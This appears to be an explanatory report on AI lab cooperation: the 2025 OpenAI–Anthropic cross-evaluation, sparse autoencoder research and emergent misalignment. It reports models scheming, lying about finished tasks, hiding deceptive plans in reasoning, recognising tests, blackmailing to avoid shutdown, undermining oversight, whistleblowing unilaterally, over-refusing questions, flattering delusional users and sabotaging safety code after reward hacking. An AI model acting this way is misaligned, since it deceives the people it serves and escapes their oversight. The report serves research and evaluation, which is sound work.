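OpenAI also told the models to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer, and then tried to persuade the models to give it. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did extremely well, much better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. This was a surprise, since reasoning had helped on most of the other tests. The most effective prompt, a calm request from someone claiming professional authority, got all but one of the models to give the answer.

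The tutor test also shows how much a model's score can depend on the API used to run it. OpenAI's API has a separate channel for developer instructions, which OpenAI left out of the main comparison because Claude lacks one. When OpenAI put the tutoring instructions in that channel, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75.

#### Wrong answers and refusals

The two companies' models differed most in how they handled questions they could not answer reliably. In one test, OpenAI asked for facts about real people, such as birth dates and spouses. In another, it asked short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. The models could not search the web in either test. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time and therefore made few false statements. On the questions about people, they declined almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more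 than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more wrong ones. GPT-4o did best of all the models tested.

On SimpleQA, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. So Claude was not noticeably more accurate when it did answer, and avoided errors mainly by answering less often. Its willingness to answer varied a lot by subject:

| SimpleQA result | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
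|---|---|---|
| History questions declined | 33% | 33% |
| Music questions declined | 62% | 81% |
| Music questions right, of those answered | 50% | 25% |
| Music questions right, of all asked (calculated from the rows above) | 19% | 5% |

A model that declines this often is frustrating to use, but a wrong answer can be worse than none. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the right balance was somewhere in between. He told Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, that OpenAI's models should decline more questions and Anthropic's should probably attempt more. The problem also came partly from the test, because all the models did extremely well on such questions when they could look things up.

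#### Scheming

OpenAI's last group of tests covered scheming, defined here as a model taking a harmful or forbidden action on its own initiative or lying about having done so. With Apollo Research, OpenAI had built 13 simulated jobs designed to elicit this behavior. In one, the model can get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the testers check whether it claims to have finished.

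OpenAI ran each job 100 times per model and averaged the 13 rates. All the averages were below 25 percent, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest averages, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse. Overall, the two companies' models performed almost equally.

Models that scheme in different patterns can have the same average rate. A model that schemed every time in two of the jobs and never in the other 11 would average 15 percent, as would a model that schemed in 15 percent of the runs of every job. The first model has two specific faults that its developer could look into, while the second has a general tendency to scheme. OpenAI therefore also counted the jobs in which each model's rate was zero, below 5 percent and below 50 percent.

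The models' written reasoning differed more than their scores. When o3 was about to lie, it typically said so openly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided words related to lying even while planning a misleading explanation, which made its reasoning harder to monitor. Both models sometimes wrote that they suspected a test, and a good score in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real work.

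### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on automation. Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with each model, often long ones in unusual settings. Anthropic also used hand-built fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason and an opportunity to do something harmful, such as leaking documents. An investigator agent then examined each model in 50 separate sessions of about 100 turns, deciding for itself what to try next.

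The largest differences were in how readily the models helped people who wanted to do harm. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or either Claude model to give detailed help with simulated requests about illegal drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion beyond the request itself. Opus 4 resisted more than those three OpenAI models but sometimes helped too. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Some outside safeguards were relaxed for these tests, so the results don't show how much help an ordinary customer could have got.

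Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users when it should not. Some models eventually endorsed the delusions of simulated users who showed signs of paranoia. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. They tended to object at first and give way later in the conversation, so a test of only one or two exchanges would miss the problem.

To test whistleblowing, Anthropic gave the models broad freedom to act inside organisations committing large-scale crimes. All the models occasionally reported the wrongdoing to outsiders, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. It is debatable whether this is a fault. A human employee might deserve praise for it, but a model can misread what it sees, and its developer may not want it to contact the authorities without human approval.

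Anthropic tested self-preservation by letting the models learn that someone was about to shut them down and giving them material they could use for blackmail. All of them attempted blackmail at least sometimes. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a separate 2025 study, found blackmail rates of 96 percent for Opus 4 and 80 percent for GPT-4.1 in a scenario designed to provoke it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 95 percent in the same study, so the problem was not limited to these two companies. Anthropic also tested whether the models could secretly undermine human oversight, and the Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they were better at long tasks in general.

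Anthropic also tested whether the models refused too much, and o3 did worst. It wrongly refused in about 4 percent of the extreme scenarios used in this test, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. But *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4 on most measures. Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about large-scale sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but was "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy with all of them except o3.

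### How far can anyone compare the scores?

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. One problem is that, for its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI had paid people to attack particular models, kept the conversations in which the attacks succeeded, and replayed them word for word on other models.

Suppose two models each fall for 10 percent of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If testers attack only the first model and keep the attacks that work, those attacks will beat the first model every time but the second only about 10 percent of the time. The second model will look far safer, although the two are equally weak. The effect in the 2025 exercise was surely smaller, because the attackers had not worked on every OpenAI model in the comparison. But OpenAI said it had expected Claude to do well on this test because the prompts targeted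 OpenAI's own models.

The scheming tests have the same weakness. OpenAI developed almost all of them against its smaller reasoning models, particularly o3-mini, yet the two companies' models performed about equally. If the design put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, the results may make Claude look better by comparison, and tasks designed to tempt Claude might have led it to scheme more often.

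Anthropic's tests had their own biases. Most of them ran the models through plain-text tools that did not follow OpenAI's advice for using its API, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini. Some tests also needed prefill, where the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it, but OpenAI's API does not offer this to outsiders. Anthropic also had Claude models summarise and score much of the output. These models may have scored other Claude models too high or too low, and it is hard to say which.

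Each company also knew its own models much better than its rival's. It knew which settings made them perform best, and it had spent months using tests like these to correct them.

Findings that went against the likely bias are more convincing. Anthropic's tools probably put o3 at a disadvantage, but it still did better than Anthropic's best model. That result deserves some weight, and more than Claude's narrow lead in following standing instructions.

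The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because both companies have long since replaced all six models. OpenAI's finding about its grader is still useful. The grader made mistakes with every model, but more with Claude, whose replies more often steered the user towards something harmless instead of refusing. A company that tests only its own models may not notice that its grader has trouble with a different style of answer.

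### What did the companies learn and change?

OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had largely confirmed what it already believed. It said its reasoning models had performed well and that it was already working on most of the faults Anthropic found. It particularly valued the tests it would not have written itself, including those on whistleblowing, spiritual conversations and what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour. It found the tests easy enough to run but wanted more standard tools next time, and thought government institutes in the US and UK were well placed to provide them.

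OpenAI pointed to GPT-5 as an improvement, saying it was less sycophantic, less prone to making up facts and harder to misuse. But GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI attributed the improvements to work already under way. The testing may have influenced some late decisions, but there is no clear example of OpenAI changing a model because of something Anthropic found.

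OpenAI later made progress on scheming. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might explain part of the drop. OpenAI again worked with Apollo Research, and it did not present the work as a result of the exchange with Anthropic.

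It is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything in Claude. Anthropic's main conclusion was that there are so many ways to design a test scenario that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone." It released some of its test materials so that others could use them without a special arrangement, and later published Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Petri may matter more to the field than the exchange with OpenAI did, because a small research group can run it but could not have negotiated relaxed safeguards with both companies.

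### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, after the testing but before the results were published, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API over a different use of Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for testing ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models.

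OpenAI replied that comparing its models with those of other companies was normal in the industry and helped improve safety. It had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude's answers with those of its own models on programming, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

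That exception allowed further exercises, but it is difficult to apply. A test that shows how Claude handles questions about self-harm is a safety evaluation, but if OpenAI then uses the answers to improve GPT-5, the test has also helped to build a competing product. Anthropic would see the same prompts either way, so it could not tell from them how the answers were used.

Zaremba told Zeff that the cut-off was unrelated to the joint exercise, and the team that lost access had not taken part in it. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude and hoped to make such testing "something that happens more regularly". Both men hoped that other companies would join in. But Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, earlier that year after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. A company's access to Claude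 could therefore depend on commercial events that had little to do with safety, and a lasting arrangement for mutual testing would need firmer terms.

### The agreement they discussed in 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to agreeing on such terms. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Earlier in the year, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract under which each would test the other's models for vulnerabilities and dangers. Each would get API access to models the other was already selling, but not to unreleased ones. Both would guarantee not to keep the other's data.

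The promise about data probably had to do with distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. A tester collects thousands of a rival's answers and, without such a promise, could later train on them. But a strict ban on keeping data would make testing harder. In 2025, OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by reviewing answers by hand, and it published some of those answers to support its findings. The published summary does not explain what counted as the other company's data, so it is unclear whether the contract would still have allowed this.

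The larger limitation is that the tests excluded unreleased models. A rival's findings would have come too late to delay a launch, and customers would already have been using any model found to be dangerous.

The companies apparently never signed the deal. Ehsan (2026) says in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors, that they reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on a podcast's account of other reporting.

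Ehsan suggests several explanations. Testing would show a rival where a model fails, would give it material for distillation, and could create legal trouble. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, had floated a similar testing scheme and argued that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. Musk offered this as a reason the scheme would work, but a company's lawyers may see it as a reason to stay out, because a company that never invited a warning would have no record of one to explain in court.

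The reported terms make the first two explanations less persuasive. Any customer can already probe a model that is on sale, and the promise about data was meant to limit distillation. The worry about liability is harder to answer. The contract covered only models already on sale, but a company that kept selling one after a written warning would be in a similar position to the one Musk described. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, nevertheless called mutual testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

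It is also unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic have held a second round without a formal contract, or whether Google or any other company has joined one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the press that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks by mid-September 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, citing Bloomberg). That work may include testing, but its clearest product so far is the plan for a standards body.

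One-sided testing has continued. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in simulated jobs. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic, and the models came from several companies, including Anthropic. Studies like this need only ordinary API access, but they can't show how a rival's model behaves with its external safeguards relaxed. In 2025, relaxing those safeguards required the rival's consent.

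## How do companies advance a shared problem by working separately and publishing?

Rival companies can build on each other's results while working separately on the same research problem. One publishes a method, another tries it on its own models and changes it, and a third starts from the changed version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved the sparse autoencoder this way in 2023 and 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of features, patterns that people can often recognise and name. The companies fixed several technical faults in the method within months. They took longer to discover that the method was less useful than they had hoped, partly because they had been tracking measures that were only weakly related to usefulness.

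### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and passes each token through a stack of layers. The layers contain neurons, each of which produces one number per token, called its activation. Most neurons respond to more than one kind of text, rather than only to French or only to legal language, and this makes models harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small Anthropic research model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

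Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron appears to respond to unrelated things. A model benefits from tracking far more features than it has neurons. Because only a few of those features occur in any one passage, the model can represent each with its own combination of neurons, even if the combinations overlap. A neuron therefore takes part in the combinations for many features, which may be unrelated.

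Anthropic first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. A model with few neurons predicts text better if one neuron covers two topics vaguely than if it covers one precisely and no neuron covers the other. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and tried to separate the features after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

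A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each feature has a direction, which is the combination of neurons it stands for. The decoder approximates the original activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength.

Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss with two terms. If every direction has length 1, the version that Anthropic used comes down to

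$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here *x* is the list of real activations, *x̂* is the rebuilt list, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, which can't be negative. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features at once for every token, and people couldn't interpret the result.

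In a simple example, a layer has two neurons and three features. Legal language has the direction (1, 0), French has (0, 1) and recipes have (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron responds to both legal language and recipes, so a researcher can't tell from its activation alone which of them is present. In this example, the two activations are 3 and 4, and λ is 1.

| Active features | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
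|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal 3, French 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Recipe 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipe 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

A French legal document and a recipe would produce the same activations here. The penalty favours the recipe because it takes one feature instead of two. This assumes the simpler description is correct, so the autoencoder would be wrong if the text was a French legal document. Such coincidences should be rarer in a real layer, which has hundreds or thousands of neurons.

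The last row shows a fault in this version of the loss. The loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives the recipe feature a strength of 4.5 instead of its true strength of 5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind later changed the method to get rid of it.

### Three companies improve the method

The method began outside the frontier companies, when researchers responded to Anthropic's 2022 study of superposition in toy models by trying sparse autoencoders. One of these efforts produced *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023), which came out shortly before Anthropic's own paper. In that paper, Bricken and colleagues credited the outside work and relied on it. They had studied a model with a single layer, and the outside groups had already found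 readable features in models with several.

#### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from Anthropic's test model, which had 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training text, but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic. They also found a very similar feature in a second model trained from a different random starting point.

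To check a larger sample, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude model describe each feature and neuron, then use the description to guess which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The difference is clear, but a good deal remains unexplained. The researchers found no satisfactory single measure of an autoencoder's quality, so they read examples and checked several rough statistics instead.

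#### Anthropic moves to a commercial model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers set a feature for chatbot-style dialogue far below zero, Claude stopped calling itself an AI and described itself as a person.

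Larger autoencoders split broad features into narrower ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became eleven in the largest. Even the largest was far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require an autoencoder with roughly a billion working features. Finding every feature in every layer might take more computing power than training Claude did.

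Many features were also dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead, which left some 12 million in use.

#### OpenAI changes which features stay active

A month later, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The researchers compared their method with Anthropic's 2023 design, and used Anthropic's definition of a dead feature and its approach to estimating how results improve with computing power. They replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. With *k* set to 1 in the example above, it keeps only the recipe feature, and no penalty pushes that feature's strength down from 5 to 4.5.

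They also reduced the number of dead features. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of their features died. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, only 7 percent were dead.

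OpenAI released its code, autoencoders for the small and freely available GPT-2, and a website for browsing features from GPT-4. Outsiders could repeat the GPT-2 work but could only look at the GPT-4 results.

#### Google DeepMind adds a threshold

Google DeepMind had already published a variant called Gated in April 2024, and OpenAI found that TopK performed about as well. In July, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced another, JumpReLU. It gives each feature a threshold θ that the autoencoder learns during training. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), an outside study that used the method, gives the formulas, which amount to

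$$f = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

where *z* is the feature's strength before the threshold. In the example, legal language plus French now costs 2 and the recipe costs 1, and lowering the recipe from 5 to 4.5 saves nothing. JumpReLU can also use more features on a complicated passage than on a simple one, whereas TopK keeps the same number for every token.

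Counting features also complicates training, because training follows gradual slopes in the loss and a count jumps from one whole number to the next. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximation in place of the missing slope. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, JumpReLU reconstructed the activations more faithfully than Gated or TopK with the same number of active features.

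Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. It covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Training the collection took far more computing power than most universities could afford, so the release probably helped outside researchers more than the improved formula did.

#### Scores that don't match

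Within ten months, the three companies had moved from studying a toy model to studying commercial ones and had found two ways to avoid shrinkage. It is much harder to say how much the autoencoders had improved.

| Work | Model studied | Features | How well the autoencoder rebuilt the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer research model | 4,096 | Recovered 79% of the loss |
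| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | Explained at least 65% of the variation in activations |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | Recovered 98.2% of the loss |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | Various sizes | Beat Gated and TopK at equal sparsity |

OpenAI's 98.2 percent can't be compared with Anthropic's 79 percent because the two scores use different baselines. Researchers replace the real activations with the rebuilt ones, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and compare that with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Anthropic zeroed the output of one part of a small model. OpenAI zeroed the residual stream, the running total that carries information from each layer to the next, which does enormous damage and so raises the score.

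Suppose the rebuilt activations raise a model's prediction loss by 0.18. The autoencoder scores 98.2 percent if zeroing the activations would raise the loss by 10, but the same autoencoder scores only 82 percent if zeroing them would raise it by 1.

Gao and colleagues pointed out this flaw themselves and proposed a more demanding measure. On that measure, the autoencoder behind the 98.2 percent figure looked much worse. With it in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

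### Google DeepMind finds the features disappointing in practice

These scores did not measure whether the features were useful in practice. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an update whose title began *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, comparing classifiers built from autoencoder features with linear probes, which are weighted sums of the model's activations fitted using labelled examples.

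The plain probes did almost perfectly, including on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the feature-based classifiers did worse. The team had expected the features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training examples. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

Nine months later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reviewed what had gone wrong. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging its progress by how faithfully the autoencoders rebuilt activations with few features. It had improved those scores without knowing how much error was acceptable. Results had also been poor on unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). The team now thought it would have learned more, and sooner, from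 practical tasks.

Google DeepMind took some of its evidence from Anthropic's published work when it explained why it had moved away from autoencoders, a method that Anthropic had done the most to promote. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become so good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had found the best direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoder features did no better.

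#### Where the method still helps

In June 2025, a group of academics including Kenny Peng and Jon Kleinberg published the most persuasive reply to the negative results, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. It accepts those results and makes a narrower claim for autoencoders. If a researcher already knows what to look for, labelled examples and a probe will usually work better. Autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know, because they produce a list of candidates without the researcher having to specify what to find. Nanda and colleagues reached much the same view, and mentioned that autoencoders had helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model.

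Anthropic kept using similar features. Its *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the question came with a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. The researchers traced much of the drop to a single feature connected with refusal, and turning it down raised accuracy to 93 percent. This is a practical success, although Anthropic asked readers to treat it like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

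#### From listing features to tracing circuits

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In 2024, Anthropic found that when Claude 3 Sonnet was given the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, features for some of the intermediate steps were active. In March 2025, the company published a fuller method called circuit tracing, which graphs how features affect each other as the model produces an answer. Its main demonstrations used Claude 3.5 Haiku, another model with closed weights.

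Anthropic later released software for tracing circuits in open models. This led to a joint report in August 2025, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the nonprofits EleutherAI and Decode Research. The report collected attempts to reproduce and extend the method, many of them on small open models such as Gemma 2. The method still had large gaps. The graphs included the autoencoders' unexplained errors, and they didn't explain why the model drew on particular earlier words.

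The landscape report is an unusual case in which separate work led to direct collaboration, and it relied on models that every participant could inspect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, had brought some of the same organisations together in January 2025, but to set out research questions.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved away from its main aim of understanding models completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

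One reason was concern that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and a similar report from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also needed to know why its models had acted as they did in several incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems.

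Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, partly because progress on ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models had been disappointing. The teams read each other's work, so the two decisions weren't independent. Anthropic's turn towards urgent safety problems doesn't show that it considers a complete account of a frontier model impossible.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) keeps the autoencoder but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. This method keeps the error term but uses readable text in place of the penalty on active features.

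Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Because training doesn't reward the method's descriptions for being true, the researchers checked such findings by other means. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

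### Emergent misalignment

The companies developed sparse autoencoders in turn, and each also tried to explain a surprising result called emergent misalignment. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, most of them outside the large companies, published *Emergent Misalignment*. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the paper among its participants' work. The group had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, using OpenAI's paid service for customising models. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI.

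The retrained model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised the idea of AI enslaving humans and gave dangerous advice. About 20 percent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The group also trained a model on the same code, but with the user asking for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and it also mattered whether writing it amounted to deceiving the user.

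OpenAI followed up in June 2025 with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Its researchers produced the effect with bad advice in other subjects, such as health, and found that reinforcement learning could cause it as well as training on examples. They then compared GPT-4o's activity before and after the harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, which suits this kind of task because the researchers did not know beforehand what they were looking for. One feature that became more active normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a well-behaved model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples was also enough to repair the misaligned model.

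Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worked on the problem with Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, who were outside the company. They used Alibaba's open Qwen models and a simpler technique. They averaged one misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its harmless ones, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Removing that direction reduced misbehaviour even in models trained on different bad examples. They released their models and data, so other groups could check the result, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with the GPT-4o features.

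Anthropic asked whether the same thing could happen by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive, and in about 12 percent of attempts at one task it sabotaged code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated. As with the computer security class in the original experiment, the same act did less harm to the model's general behaviour when someone had permitted it.

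The follow-ups support each other better than the autoencoder scores do. They used different models, kinds of training and methods of examining the models, yet all found that training a model on narrow bad behavior can make it misbehave more broadly. OpenAI also found a feature in GPT-4o that it could turn down, and the Google DeepMind researchers found a direction in Qwen that they could turn down. It is less certain that these are the same thing, because nobody could look for OpenAI's feature in Qwen or apply the Qwen direction to GPT-4o without OpenAI's help. Nanda and colleagues have since suggested preventing emergent misalignment without changing the training data as one of the practical tasks for testing new interpretability methods.

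### What did the companies gain and lose by working separately?

The main benefit of working separately was that each company's results provided an independent check on the others'. If Anthropic alone had found readable features, they might have been peculiar to Claude or to the way Anthropic trained its autoencoders. Separate teams could also pursue different ideas and change course freely, whereas a joint project would have had to settle on one plan. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of autoencoders in March 2025 while Anthropic was still investing in circuit tracing, and the field learned from both decisions.

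Because the companies worked separately, they duplicated work. All three spent part of 2024 on shrinkage or dead features. Templeton and colleagues had tried a different penalty against shrinkage, which improved the scores but made the features harder to interpret, and they reported this failure in a single sentence. Most failures probably go unreported, so rivals repeat them. The companies had economic reasons to accept this duplication, since closer cooperation would have meant opening their models to each other.

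Closed models were the more serious problem for the research. Anthropic left the size of Claude 3 Sonnet out of its 2024 paper and removed the units from some graphs, for safety and competitive reasons. Readers could see that larger autoencoders worked better but could not work out how large an autoencoder they would need for a model of a given size.

Companies have partly made up for this by publishing versions of their tools for open models, which outsiders can then improve. Anthropic did this with its text-producing autoencoders. In 2026, it also introduced the Jacobian lens, a way of reading concepts from a model's middle layers. Other researchers posted a more faithful version on the forum LessWrong, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a further version that includes their improvement, with code that anyone can use. However, an open model may lack the behaviour that made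 the closed one worth studying.

Separate teams can also share a mistaken assumption. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all built on the view that single neurons were too muddled to be worth studying directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues at Goodfire challenged that view. They found that neurons activate more selectively than people had thought, and that short descriptions can predict what they do. Many neurons still have more than one role, so the earlier observations were not simply wrong. But if the result holds across models, some of the effort to replace neurons with learned features was unnecessary.

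The companies' teams were less separate than their papers suggest, which may help explain why they shared the assumption. Hoagy Cunningham, lead author of the 2023 paper from outside the companies, was at Anthropic by the time it published its work on Claude 3 Sonnet. Jeffrey Wu worked on OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-4 and later on Anthropic's autoencoders that produce text.

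## How do competitors use published results?

Competitors often use an important published result within about a year, usually adapting it to their own purposes. OpenAI built its GPT models on a network design from Google, Meta planned its first LLaMA models around a rule from DeepMind, and several companies trained reasoning models with a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google and DeepMind gave up an advantage by publishing, although Google co-founder Sergey Brin mostly blames Google's failure to invest in its own invention. Anthropic gained from giving away a technical standard, which became more useful to Anthropic's customers as rivals adopted it.

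### A network design: Google's transformer

Before 2017, most language networks were recurrent. They read a text one word at a time and updated a running summary as they went, which made training slow. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) replaced recurrence with attention. For each word, the network calculates how much to draw on each of the other words in the passage. It can do this for every word in a training text at once, so a company can spread the work over many chips. Their design, the transformer, beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, and took much less time to train.

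*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper written mostly by Google researchers, described the transformer in enough detail for others to rebuild it. OpenAI did so within a year. In June 2018, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, presented the first GPT model, a 12-layer transformer that largely followed the original. It used only the half of the network that generates text, a variant that Google researchers had already tried for writing documents.

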